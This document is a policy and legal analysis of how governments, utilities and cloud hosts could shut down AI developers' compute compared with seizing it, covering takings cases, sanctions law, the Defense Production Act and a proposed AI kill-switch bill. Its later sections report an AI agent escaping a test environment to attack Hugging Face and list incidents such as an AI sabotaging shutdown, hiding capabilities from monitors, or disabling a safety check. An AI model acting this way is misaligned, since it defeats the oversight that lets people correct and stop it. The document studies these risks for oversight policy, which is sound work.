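A large data centre usually has its own high-voltage connection to the grid. The grid operator can cut this connection in seconds by opening circuit breakers, without involving the site's computers or staff. Batteries and diesel generators can keep some or all of the site running for a time, and a data centre with its own gas turbines may not need the grid at all. A short power cut does little lasting harm, because the developer can resume a training run from the last saved copy of the model when the power returns.

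Utilities and grid operators normally hold the power to disconnect data centres, under the supervision of regulators, and a government may be able to direct them in an emergency. When electricity is short, disconnecting one large data centre may prevent blackouts in thousands of homes. This makes the power much easier to justify to a legislature than a power to take data centres over, and legislators don't need a view about AI to accept it.

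A shortage justifies a disconnection only while it lasts, and most shortages end within hours or days. To keep a site disconnected for longer, the operator would need another reason. Electricity companies generally do not build AI models, so they have little to gain from helping one developer beat another. Anyone hoping to use the grid against a rival would have to persuade or order the operator to help.

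A grid operator can cut power to a site but can't single out one company within it, so if two developers rent space in the same building, opening its breakers stops both. A developer with sites in several regions would also keep most of its compute if one site lost power. With five equal sites, for example, it would keep 80%. If frontier compute doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, that loss would put the developer only about two months behind. To remove it from the frontier, somebody would have to disconnect most of its sites and keep them disconnected, probably with the help of several utilities.

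However, there may be few sites to disconnect. Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. A national government that could direct all its utilities would need to give them only a short list of sites. Small clusters that can run a finished model would stay connected, so disconnection threatens a developer's training more than its use of existing models.

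Disconnection is also easy to verify, which is why it appears in plans for a general halt. Barnett suggests that rival states that did not trust each other's monitoring software could, as a last resort, power off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. Both states would then lose the economic benefit of running their existing models. A state that cut power only to a favoured company's domestic competitor would not lose that benefit, because the favoured company's data centres would still have electricity.

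### Withholding updates, parts and service

A manufacturer can weaken a machine it has already sold by refusing to support it. The F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allied countries fly, is a well-known example. Kellerman says it has no hidden kill switch, but quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how the United States could still ground it. The aircraft depends on constant maintenance, software updates, and intelligence for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official interviewed by Farrell and Newman said that all of this "flows back through the United States", which could block it.

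AI clusters also need maintenance. Owners need replacements when chips, cables or cooling equipment fail, and they need updates to the low-level software to fix faults and support new equipment. A supplier knows who has bought what, so it can withhold parts and updates from one customer and resume supplying them whenever it likes.

Refusing repairs would usually be a slow way to stop a developer. Suppose 1% of a cluster's chips fail each month and the owner cannot replace them. The cluster still has about 89% of its chips after a year and about 79% after two. The owner can also repair some broken machines with parts from others. Refusing to sell new chips does far more harm because the developer's stock stays the same while frontier training runs keep growing, as with an export ban.

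Security updates could be more urgent. If someone discovers a serious flaw in the software that manages a cluster, an owner who can't get the fix must either run vulnerable machines or take them offline. A manufacturer could do a lot of damage by withholding the fix, without sending any signal to the chips. It could also claim the delay was innocent, since updates and spare parts are often late for ordinary reasons.

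Governments can apply this pressure through several layers of suppliers. In August 2020, the United States restricted the sale of foreign-made chips to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei if they were produced with American software or technology. Kellerman quotes researchers who found that chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American software, intellectual property and manufacturing equipment if they kept supplying Huawei. The restrictions seriously disrupted Huawei's chip supply, although the United States had no direct authority over many of the companies involved. Similar measures would be easier to apply to AI chips, because a few factories produce nearly all the high-end ones.

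The Huawei restrictions cut off future supplies but left the company's existing machines running. They are therefore better evidence that a government can gradually deprive a competitor of hardware than that it can switch off the hardware a competitor already has.

### Why a supplier might hesitate

The usual objection is that suppliers want to stay in business. Milward told the MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, it "would not have a business for very long". He said the company had promised in its contracts to support customers, was willing to defend its government customers in US courts, and offered a version of its cloud that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to Microsoft.

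This is a good reason to doubt that a cloud company would cut off a large customer on a whim. In each dispute above, the supplier was responding to something outside the market, such as a riot, a sanction or a newspaper investigation. None of these disputes shows a supplier cutting off a customer for commercial advantage. A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can also negotiate a better contract than Parler's, with long notice periods and heavy penalties.

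But the word "willingly" doesn't cover the case that worried the MPs, in which the US government compels Microsoft to act. Milward was answering Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, who had just said that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". Even if a contract commits Microsoft to fight an order in court, the company must still obey the order if the courts uphold it. Customers may also forgive a supplier that had no choice, so obeying the government would damage its reputation less than acting on its own.

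The risk of losing customers also deters a company less when chips are scarce. Richardson described demand for AI computing as "violent", and said that the capacity CoreWeave builds either meets existing demand or can be sold as soon as it arrives. A company with a $55 billion backlog can rent a suspended customer's chips to the next customer in line and lose very little revenue. If demand for AI fell and data centres were half empty, the same company would have much more reason to keep every customer.

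How much a cutoff worries other customers depends on how the provider explains it. AWS told Parler that it posed "a very real risk to public safety", and Smith presented the Israeli decision as enforcing a long-standing rule against mass surveillance. Most customers could assume they would never be in that position. A cloud company that cut off an AI developer after a serious accident could give a similar explanation, and might even gain customers.

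Financial penalties do not fully solve the problem either. Parler admitted that money could compensate for much of the harm it was suffering, and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington treated this as weakening Parler's case for getting its service back immediately. Compensation is a reasonable substitute for restored service for most businesses, but a developer that receives a large payment three years after losing its cluster cannot use it to train the models it missed. A supplier that expected to gain a monopoly might also be willing to pay the damages.

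### Hosts that compete with their customers

The restraints are weakest when the supplier also builds AI models, because its AI business benefits while a rival's cluster is down, even though its cloud business suffers. Microsoft's cloud offers customers more than 10,000 AI services from hundreds of providers, according to Milward, and Microsoft also has an AI division. Amazon and Google likewise rent computing to other AI developers while building their own models.

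A host in this position gains more by suspending a rival than it would by disabling the rival's chips remotely, because disabled chips are useless to everyone, while a suspension gives the host working chips back. Suppose a cloud company uses 100,000 chips for its own models and rents another 100,000 to a competitor. After a suspension, it has 200,000 and the competitor has none. The host has doubled its compute in a day, which would take half a year at the growth rate Ansari reports for frontier compute. The effect is close to seizing a rival's chips, although the host owned them all along.

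Even without reading private data, the host can also see how many chips its competitor rents, when the competitor asks for more and roughly when a large training run begins. It could use this to choose the most damaging week for a suspension. It could also harm the competitor in ways that would be harder to prove than a suspension, such as giving its own researchers the newest chips first, repairing the competitor's machines last or offering poor terms when the contract is up for renewal.

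Parler accused AWS of something similar, claiming that AWS had suspended it to help Twitter, a rival social network. The judge called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". Parler had brought the claim under a law against agreements that restrain trade, but had no evidence that AWS and Twitter had made such an agreement. In December 2020, AWS had signed a contract to host Twitter's main service, but it had not yet started hosting it, so it could not have suspended Twitter for similar posts.

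An AI developer suing a host that competes with it would be in a different position from Parler. The host would have its own reason to harm the developer and could act alone, so a law against agreements might not help. But the developer could compare its treatment with that of the host's own models, which run on the same cloud. If both companies' models had caused similar accidents and the host suspended only its competitor's, the developer would have much stronger evidence of favouritism than Parler had.

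A host has commercial reasons to leave its competitors alone. They pay it rent every month, and it may own shares in them that would lose much of their value if it suspended their service. Developers can also protect themselves by using several clouds or building their own data centres, which costs more but prevents any single host from stopping them.

A single cloud company can suspend only its own customers. To leave one developer at the frontier, several cloud companies would have to act together, and each one with its own models would want those to be the models that kept running. A government does not have this problem, because it can send the same order to all of them.

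## Why the law may treat closing down more lightly than taking over

The law partly determines whether a government can stop AI developers more easily than it can take them over. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government must therefore pay the owner if a court treats its order as a taking, but usually not if the court treats it as a regulation. In two cases about wartime mines, the Supreme Court distinguished takings from regulations in a way that supports the first premise.

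### Coal mines and gold mines

In 1943, the U.S. government took possession of coal mines across the country to avert a national strike. The managers stayed in their jobs but had to act as its agents, and every mine had to fly the American flag. One owner later sued for all its operating losses during the takeover. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951) that the government had taken the company's property and owed compensation. The company recovered only part of its losses, because the lower court held the government responsible only for those caused by higher wages that a wartime labour board had ordered.

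The government had treated gold mines differently. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, wanted machinery and skilled miners for copper and other metals. It first gave gold mines the lowest priority for new machinery, and by March 1942 they had only the equipment and supplies already on hand. This was much like an export ban on future chips, since the existing machines kept working. On 8 October 1942, the Board ordered the mines to stop using those machines too.

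Operators of "nonessential" gold mines had to start closing them at once. After seven days they could not break new ore, and after 60 days they had to stop everything except basic upkeep. Mines that also produced enough strategic metal could stay open, as could small mines that limited their output. For example, a hard-rock mine that had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941 could continue at up to 100 tons a month. Wilful violation was a crime. An owner who suffered exceptional hardship could appeal only to the Board, by letter. The order stayed in force for almost 33 months, until 30 June 1945.

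Six mining companies persuaded the Court of Claims that the government owed them compensation. The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling, so the companies received nothing. Justice Burton wrote that the government "did not occupy, use, or in any manner take physical possession" of the mines. It had not forced anyone to sell equipment or change jobs. The Court held that the Board had reasonably decided that gold mining wasted workers and machines in wartime, and that the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation.

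The owners argued that the Board had hidden its real purpose. The order mentioned only scarce materials, but officials mainly hoped that unemployed gold miners would go to work in copper mines. The Court accepted that this hope was a dominant consideration and found nothing improper in it, even though disappointingly few miners moved. A government defending the shutdown of an AI developer would therefore need a reasonable purpose, but it might not have to show that the shutdown worked.

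Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that this was the only order of the Second World War that expressly required a lawful, productive industry to shut down. The owners lost all profitable use of their property, and the government got everything it wanted from the mines, which was for them to stand idle and discharge their workers. Harlan did not think compensation should depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag on the mining premises". Justice Frankfurter dissented on a narrower point. Congress had passed a special law in 1952 to let the owners sue after the deadline, and he wanted the lower court to decide whether that law already entitled them to money.

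The four stopped companies in the opening example are in much the same position as the gold mines. Harlan's objection is even stronger in their case, because someone who wants a monopoly on frontier AI gets the whole benefit when rivals' machines stand idle. But his view lost, and under the majority's reasoning it matters a great deal that the government stayed off the premises.

### The steel mills

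President Truman's seizure of the steel industry is the best-known American case of a failed takeover. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president this power.

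In these cases, the government owed nothing for closing a business and had to pay for seizing one. Truman's seizure of the mills was illegal because he lacked legal authority, which he would also have needed to close them. The War Production Board had acted under wartime laws that let the president control scarce materials. *Youngstown* would therefore be as useful to an AI developer whose chips a president had switched off without a statute as to one whose chips he had seized.

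The legal advantage of closing therefore depends on which powers Congress has granted. In 1952, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, still let the government requisition property. The government admitted it had not met the conditions for doing so, and said the procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the requisition power expire the next year but renewed the power to direct contracts and materials. A president who wants to take over an AI company now has fewer statutes to use than Truman had.

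### Would the gold-mine ruling cover a selective order?

The Board's order in *Central Eureka* applied to almost the whole gold-mining industry, rather than closing some mines and leaving a competitor to serve their customers. The small mines that stayed open could not expand to fill the gap, because the order capped their output. They had little to gain from the closures anyway, since the government bought gold at a fixed price. The Court also noted that nobody had accused the responsible officials of acting from any motive except concern for the war effort.

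An order that stopped four AI developers and spared a fifth would lack most of these features. The fifth could take its rivals' customers and use the income to buy more chips. An exemption like the one for small gold mines would limit the favoured company to its current compute, or to the work that justified the exemption, such as repairing the power grid. Without such a limit, the other four would have better grounds to argue that the government's real aim was to help the fifth.

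A court that accepted this argument might still refuse to award compensation. In footnote 12 of its opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, and cited *Youngstown*. Here, an injunction would be a court order requiring the government to let the companies switch their chips back on. The owner gets no money if the shutdown is lawful regulation, and even if it is arbitrary, the owner gets its machines back but usually no payment for the lost months.

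An injunction would help an AI developer much more than compensation, provided it came quickly. The steel companies won their final ruling in eight weeks, and a developer that won as fast would be about two months behind its rival. The gold-mine owners, who sued for money, waited almost 16 years for a decision. The steel case was unusually simple, though, because the facts were public and the only dispute was about the president's authority. A judge asked to let an AI developer restart its chips after an attack on the power grid would have to weigh a technical danger, perhaps on secret evidence, and might prefer to leave the shutdown order in place until trial.

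### Later cases on takings

The Court has changed this area of law considerably since 1958. In *Penn Central* (1978), it ruled that New York City did not have to compensate a railway company for stopping it from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. It told judges to weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Under this test, a physical invasion of property is more likely to count as a taking than a rule that adjusts economic life for the common good.

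This test gives a stopped AI developer a better argument than the gold mines' owners had. The owners could still dig up their gold in 1945, but chips lose value every month, and a model that is a year late may have no buyers. A developer that spent billions of dollars on a cluster with the government's encouragement could also argue that it never expected a shutdown. The government would reply that nobody can reasonably expect to run a dangerous machine during an emergency.

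*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) concerned a planning agency that had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The landowners argued that the government must automatically pay when it removes all use of land, even temporarily. The Court disagreed and said judges should apply the *Penn Central* test, though it suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. For an AI developer, 32 months is a long time, because frontier compute grows about fortyfold in that period at the rate Ansari reports.

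In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021), the Court moved in the opposite direction on physical entry. California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking in itself, without weighing economic harm. If three hours of access requires payment, sending government engineers to run a company's cluster almost certainly does too. The decision did not change the rule for temporary closures, so it widened the legal gap between entering a property and closing it.

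The gap may be even wider for chips than for land. In *Lucas* (1992), the Court said that owners of ordinary movable property should expect that new regulations might make it worthless. In *Horne* (2015), it held that the government must pay when it physically takes such property, in that case raisins. Together, these rulings suggest that the government must pay if it seizes a company's chips, but often need not pay if it only forbids the company to use them. Similarly, when many states closed "nonessential" businesses in 2020 to slow the spread of Covid-19, most of the federal courts that heard takings claims over the closures rejected them.

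An off-switch inside the chip complicates this. In *Loretto* (1982), the Court held that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a cable company's small boxes and wires on her building. A chip owner might argue that an off-switch under government control is a similar occupation of private property. The argument is weak if the owner bought the chip with the switch in it, but stronger if the government forces the owner to add one through new firmware on chips bought years earlier.

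### Blocking property and confiscating it

The same distinction appears more explicitly in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, including those on the International Criminal Court. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the government to "prevent or prohibit" the use of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The government can also block property while it is investigating.

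Confiscation has much stricter conditions. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and only if the property belongs to a foreign person, organisation or country that the president finds took part or helped. The law professor Stephan (2025) traces the history in *IEEPA Authorizes Asset Freezing, Not Seizing*. The older Trading with the Enemy Act let presidents seize foreigners' property in any emergency they declared. Congress left that power out of the 1977 law and restored parts of it only in 2001, after the 11 September attacks, and in 2024, for Russian state assets.

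Stephan also explains why a legislature might tolerate a power to freeze property more readily than a power to confiscate it. The government can lift a freeze on its own, and the owner keeps title throughout. After a confiscation, the government needs new authority from Congress to give the property back. A freeze is therefore easier to defend as a cautious first step, but it can lead to confiscation. In March 2003, President Bush declared that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities, and confiscated Iraqi government funds already frozen in American banks.

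A reversible freeze can still last for years. By July 2020, presidents had declared 59 emergencies under the Act, of which 33 were still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2020). The emergencies typically lasted nearly a decade. Congress can end one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

IEEPA would also remove one of a cloud company's main reasons to hesitate, the risk of being sued by the customer it cuts off. Parler could sue AWS for breach of contract. But under the U.S. Code, nobody is liable in court for what they do in good faith to comply with an order under the Act, and complying releases them from the obligation concerned. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which could mean $2 billion on a $1 billion computing contract.

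IEEPA's main limit is that it requires a foreign interest. A president could use it to stop American cloud companies from serving a Chinese developer, but not to switch off a purely American company because of a domestic danger. Many American AI developers have foreign shareholders, and an administration might argue that this gives foreigners an "interest" in the developers' chips. The term is broad, but a shareholder does not normally own a company's equipment, and the president would still need a threat that came substantially from abroad. An attack on a power grid might qualify if officials blamed it on foreign hackers. IEEPA is therefore good evidence that American law can treat denial more lightly than seizure, but much weaker evidence that it already permits denial among American rivals.

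### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act does apply to American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Most of the Act's recent uses have involved this kind of financial support. In October 2026, the Trump administration was using the Act to pay for energy projects that Republican lawmakers favoured, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

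Title I could still produce a slow version of compute denial. If a favoured developer wins a defence contract and the government gives that contract priority at every cloud company and chip supplier, the developer's orders go to the front of the queue and its rivals wait. A similar priority system cut off the gold mines' supply of machinery months before the Board closed them.

The Act might also support a faster version. Title I allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities, and the Commerce Department's rules for doing so include "directives", which can require a company to stop making something or to stop using particular facilities. No administration is known to have used one against an AI developer. A government would need a plausible shortage to justify a directive, and it could more plausibly claim to need the chips for an emergency than to need them idle. The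 power is therefore better suited to moving compute to a favoured company than to only stopping a rival.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic, an American AI developer, supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found the law ambiguous and thought that whether it allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to shut the company out of military supply chains. That fits the first premise, since officials who could not easily compel the company chose to exclude it. But losing government business did not stop Anthropic from using its chips, and officials may have had other reasons for the switch.

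Later threats have been of both kinds. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. In November 2026, Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* relayed a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press NVIDIA to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive. If officials could use the Act to choose who runs the leading chip designer, it would come close to a power of control, even if nobody took possession of anything. The discussion is not evidence that a court would have allowed this use.

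The Act's future is uncertain. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law changed the date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to Kristen Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). Congress has let the Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), some provisions have no expiry date, including one that protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

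A bill to renew the Act until 2031 passed its U.S. House committee 41 to 0 in April 2026. It would let the president use the Title I powers only in a declared emergency or disaster. It would also limit control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. That limit is sensible for most goods, but if the government froze an AI developer's chip supply for 18 months, the developer could end up with an eighth of the compute it needed.

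### Nexperia

The Dutch intervention in Nexperia shows that a government can find control harder to use than to obtain. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no Dutch government had used before. The order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions for a year. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all its shares under the control of an independent administrator. Wingtech had lost control of Nexperia, although the Dutch state did not own or run it.

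On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting certain products. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its output to China for packaging, the last step before sale. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China then began granting exemptions, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order.

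China's move had the greater immediate effect. It needed only customs officers who would refuse to let the chips leave, and it worked without a change of management or the Dutch head office's cooperation. The Dutch measures gave the new managers formal authority over the whole group, but the Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. The head office then turned to denial as well, by stopping wafer shipments to the Chinese plant.

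The comparison has limits. China's threat was powerful because many foreign factories needed the product at once, whereas an idle AI cluster mainly hurts the developer and its customers. China also already had the plant on its own territory, which is a large part of what a seizure is meant to achieve. When the minister backed down, the company's former management did not return, because the court's measures stayed in place. The case supports the claim that denial can be quick and take little effort for a state that already controls a bottleneck, but it offers little evidence about how a state acquires one.

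### What each would take in practice

To use a rival's AI company, a government or competitor has to keep a complicated operation running. It needs access to the data centre or to the accounts that control it, as well as passwords and the keys that decrypt the model files. It also needs engineers who understand the company's in-house software, and suppliers who will keep delivering power, parts and network connections. The engineers can resign. In *Central Eureka*, the Court stressed that the Board had not drafted gold miners into copper mines, and AI researchers would be harder to replace than miners.

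Stopping the company requires much less than taking it over. If the directors obey, one letter is enough. If they refuse, a cloud company can suspend the account, a utility can cut the power, or an official can refuse to sign a chip licence. None of them needs to know how the model works. A shutdown is also easy to verify, whereas a government that had seized a cluster would struggle to tell whether resentful engineers were doing their best work.

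However, a government can also seize a company through paperwork alone. In the coal and steel cases, the government left the existing managers in charge and told them they now worked for the state. If an AI company's directors and staff would accept that, taking control would need little more effort than ordering a shutdown. Closing a company therefore has the greatest practical advantage over seizing it when the company resists.

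The difficulty of taking over a rival also depends on what the company wants to take. A cloud company already owns the chips it rents to a rival, so the hard things to seize are the rival's trained models and the people who can improve them.

Closing a company causes political trouble that seizing it can avoid. Truman wanted to take over the steel mills to keep them making steel for the army. If the government closed an AI company with hundreds of millions of users, they would notice within minutes and many businesses would lose a tool they depend on, but if it quietly took control, the chatbot would keep working. Even if the public accepted a shutdown of a few days after a disaster, it might resist a long one more strongly than a change of management.

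A party that only stops others gains no AI of its own. A government with no frontier developer on its side would still need to seize a company or make a deal with one after switching everyone off. The first premise is most plausible for a party that already has a leading developer, or can count on the loyalty of one, and needs only to remove the others.

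## How a shutdown power becomes selective in a crisis

A party allied with a leading AI developer can gain a monopoly by switching off the other developers' hardware only if it can spare its ally's. Chip licences would make this technically simple, since each licence applies to a single chip. But a legislature is unlikely to pass a law for shutting down one company's rivals, so anyone who wanted to do this lawfully would have to use a power written for every large developer. The second premise therefore depends on how easily an official could use such a power against only some of them.

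The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan safety bill now before Congress, is a good test case. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful AI systems. Nobody has suggested that its sponsors want to help a particular developer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent combined an OpenAI GPT model with another that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out complicated cyberattacks when the agent escaped its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

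Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. According to a press release from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill addressed both the breach and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which had led Anthropic to take two models offline.

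The bill may not have applied to the breach. It counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this one began inside a test, with an unreleased model. OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was a test. DHS could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agent had left. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

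The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation.

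### What the bill would let officials order

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' revenue. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have 90 days to write the rules.

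An emergency order requires a "covered incident", and there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

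The last kind is very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described it as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require any particular level of risk. One of the bill's examples is a system that changes "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. A coding agent that disabled a customer's safety check to finish a job sooner would seem to qualify, even if nobody was harmed.

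After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order "the covered entity at issue" to act. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

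A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. One with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine out of that. The same order would put much more pressure on a small developer than on a large one. Neither company would probably hold out for long, because DHS could ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

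The bill also limits the Secretary's power. The Secretary can act only after an incident has happened. The text does not allow action on risk alone, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system poses "a credible risk" of catastrophe. Any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. When DHS writes the rules, it must consider milder measures, such as throttling a model or returning to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

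Congress would receive a report on each order, naming the company and explaining the Secretary's decision. A Secretary who stopped four companies would have to justify all four decisions to legislators, including some from the other party. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, so it could arrive after the damage was done.

The company, not the government, would operate the switch. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, so it could later restart the model and contest the government's account of what happened.

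Finally, all the listed actions concern models and their users, so the Secretary's order would usually be a recall rather than compute denial. The order "may include" these actions, which leaves some room for others, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to let DHS close whole data centres. The bill is therefore better evidence of how officials could choose targets than of how much compute they could take from them.

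### One attack and five developers

Suppose the bill is already law when the AI system in the opening example disables the regional power grid. Four of the five leading developers sell access to their best models. The fifth has kept its best model for its own researchers and earns little from its public products. Investigators know that the attacking agent ran on rented servers, but not whose model it used.

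The bill covers the first four developers but not the fifth, which neither sells its best model nor earns $500 million from anything else. A project the government ran for itself would probably be outside the bill, which also exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, for the same reason. The revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare small businesses and regulate models that millions of people use, but it leaves the Secretary unable to stop the most secretive of the five developers.

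The law is harder to apply to a developer that sells one model and keeps a stronger one to itself. The definition of a covered company refers to the system it sells. But an order can apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity", a term that includes every system above the $100 million computing threshold. DHS could argue that selling one large model brings all of a company's large models under the law. The company would answer that Congress meant only the product on sale.

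New models raise a similar problem. A model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, so under a strict reading the bill would not cover it until the following January, when its successor might already be on sale. DHS could avoid this by treating all of a company's models as one technology, or by changing the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year. When it updates them, it must consider national security, the burden on small businesses, and any other factors the Secretary thinks relevant. American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and invite comments, so an official could not easily redraw the boundary in the middle of a blackout, and would find it easier to do so quietly the year before.

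The Secretary must next determine that an incident has occurred and identify the company where it happened. The bill sets no standard of proof. An order might be based only on a resemblance between the attacking model's style of writing and code and that of one developer's products, although developers train on much of the same text and their models can resemble one another. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people might have to decide before they have all the information.

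The evidence can also change quickly. In November 2026, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States, affecting Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said on 17 November that investigators had concluded the outages were not a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by a foreign state. If officials had blamed an AI-led attack on the first day and shut down a developer, they would have acted on a theory that investigators later rejected.

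To stop all four developers over the grid attack, the Secretary would need an incident at each of them. The Secretary might find these in the reports companies must file within 15 days of learning about any incident. After a year or two, DHS would probably hold several loss-of-control reports from each large developer. The bill requires only that an incident "has occurred" and sets no limit on its age, so an official could cite an old report from one company and ignore a similar one from another. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public could not easily compare them. The most honest companies would also have given the government the most grounds for an order.

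Proportionality is a fairly strong defence against this. A coding agent's misbehaviour eight months ago hardly justifies shutting down a company after a blackout that it may not have caused. The D.C. Circuit would probably recognise the pretext eventually, but the order would stay in force until then unless the court suspended it.

Defence gives officials a more respectable reason to choose among developers. Suppose one of the four covered developers supplies the model the military uses to find intruders in its networks. The bill does not exempt such a model, but the Secretary could still spare it, because the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and a decision not to issue one requires no report to Congress. The intelligence director, whom the Secretary must consult, would have good reason to point out that the military depends on this model and could do without the others.

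The exemption could easily be justified, because it would be foolish to switch off the best tool for finding hostile software while that software is still spreading through the grid. This justification covers only the model's use in defence, but an official would probably exempt the whole company, which could then go on selling to the public, training its next model and signing up its competitors' customers. Exempting only the military's copies would protect the networks just as well.

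When the blackout ends, somebody has to decide who restarts first. The bill requires DHS to check that a company has carried out an order, but contains no procedure for lifting the order and no end date. If DHS has ordered three developers to stop, and its only team of inspectors needs three weeks for each, the companies will restart after three, six and nine weeks. The first will have a six-week advantage over the last, even if the inspectors treat everyone fairly and find nothing wrong. An official who wanted to help one company would only have to put it at the front of the queue. This would be harder to challenge than the original order, because some company has to go first.

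In this crisis, the Secretary could produce a very unequal result without obviously breaking the law. The fifth developer escapes because of the revenue test, the military's supplier because nobody orders it to stop, and one of the remaining three because its inspection comes first. A sensible official might give any of these reasons. That makes the second premise plausible for a government acting under a law like this one, though several developers would still be operating, and a court could correct part of the inequality.

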